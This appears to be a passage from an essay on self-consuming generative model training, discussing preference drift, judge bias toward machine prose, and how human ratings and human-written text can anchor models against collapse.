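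Later work tested less favourable conditions. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) included some malicious selections, which a limited amount of real data did not offset. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) drops the assumption that people's tastes stay fixed. If readers come to prefer what models give them, their preferences and the model can drift together, and variety can disappear while the two still agree. Experiments with image models and with GPT-2 trained on news supported this, but the preferences were simulated with equations. Nobody has measured such a shift in the people who label preference pairs.

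### Anchors for answers that no program can check

Advice, stories and literary translations can't be checked as a whole against a correct answer, though parts of them may be. A doctor could verify what a reply claims about scar tissue and whether it recommends an examination, while a judge rates its warmth. This resembles the mixture in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, and it protects the facts but doesn't stop the style from drifting.

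The judge could also commit to written criteria or runnable tests instead of a final answer, which Zhou suggests but leaves to future work. Before reading any reply about the eardrum, a judge might note that a good one must explain the pain cautiously and recommend an examination. A smooth reply that blamed scar tissue outright would then be less likely to win. But the criteria come from the same model, so they could have the same bias toward machine prose. Agreement between samples worked for programs with a single output, but it suits this kind of writing badly because it would reward a model for writing the same story every time.

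Fresh human ratings are the most direct way to keep a model in agreement with people. They have to cover the current model's answers, since each round can produce kinds of text that earlier raters never saw. Developers should also keep some ratings out of training as a hidden check like Zhou's. The 1% that sufficed for school mathematics is a poor guide to how many ratings a developer needs, because an answer key is almost always right, while readers often disagree.

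Human text is the natural anchor for style and range, provided it covers the kinds of answer the developer wants to keep. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) stresses that the outcome depends on which original data remain. For example, a core of popular Reddit stories would do little to preserve terse medical replies. The developer also has to know that people wrote the text, and it is easy to be wrong about this, as the UltraChat dialogues and the short stories show.

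How human text is used in training matters just as much. It stabilizes the model when the model learns to imitate it, as in Hardt's mixture, or when it is the chosen answer in a pair, as in SPIN with a suitable penalty. Human text used as the rejected answer destabilizes the model, and adding more of it only teaches the model more precisely what to avoid.
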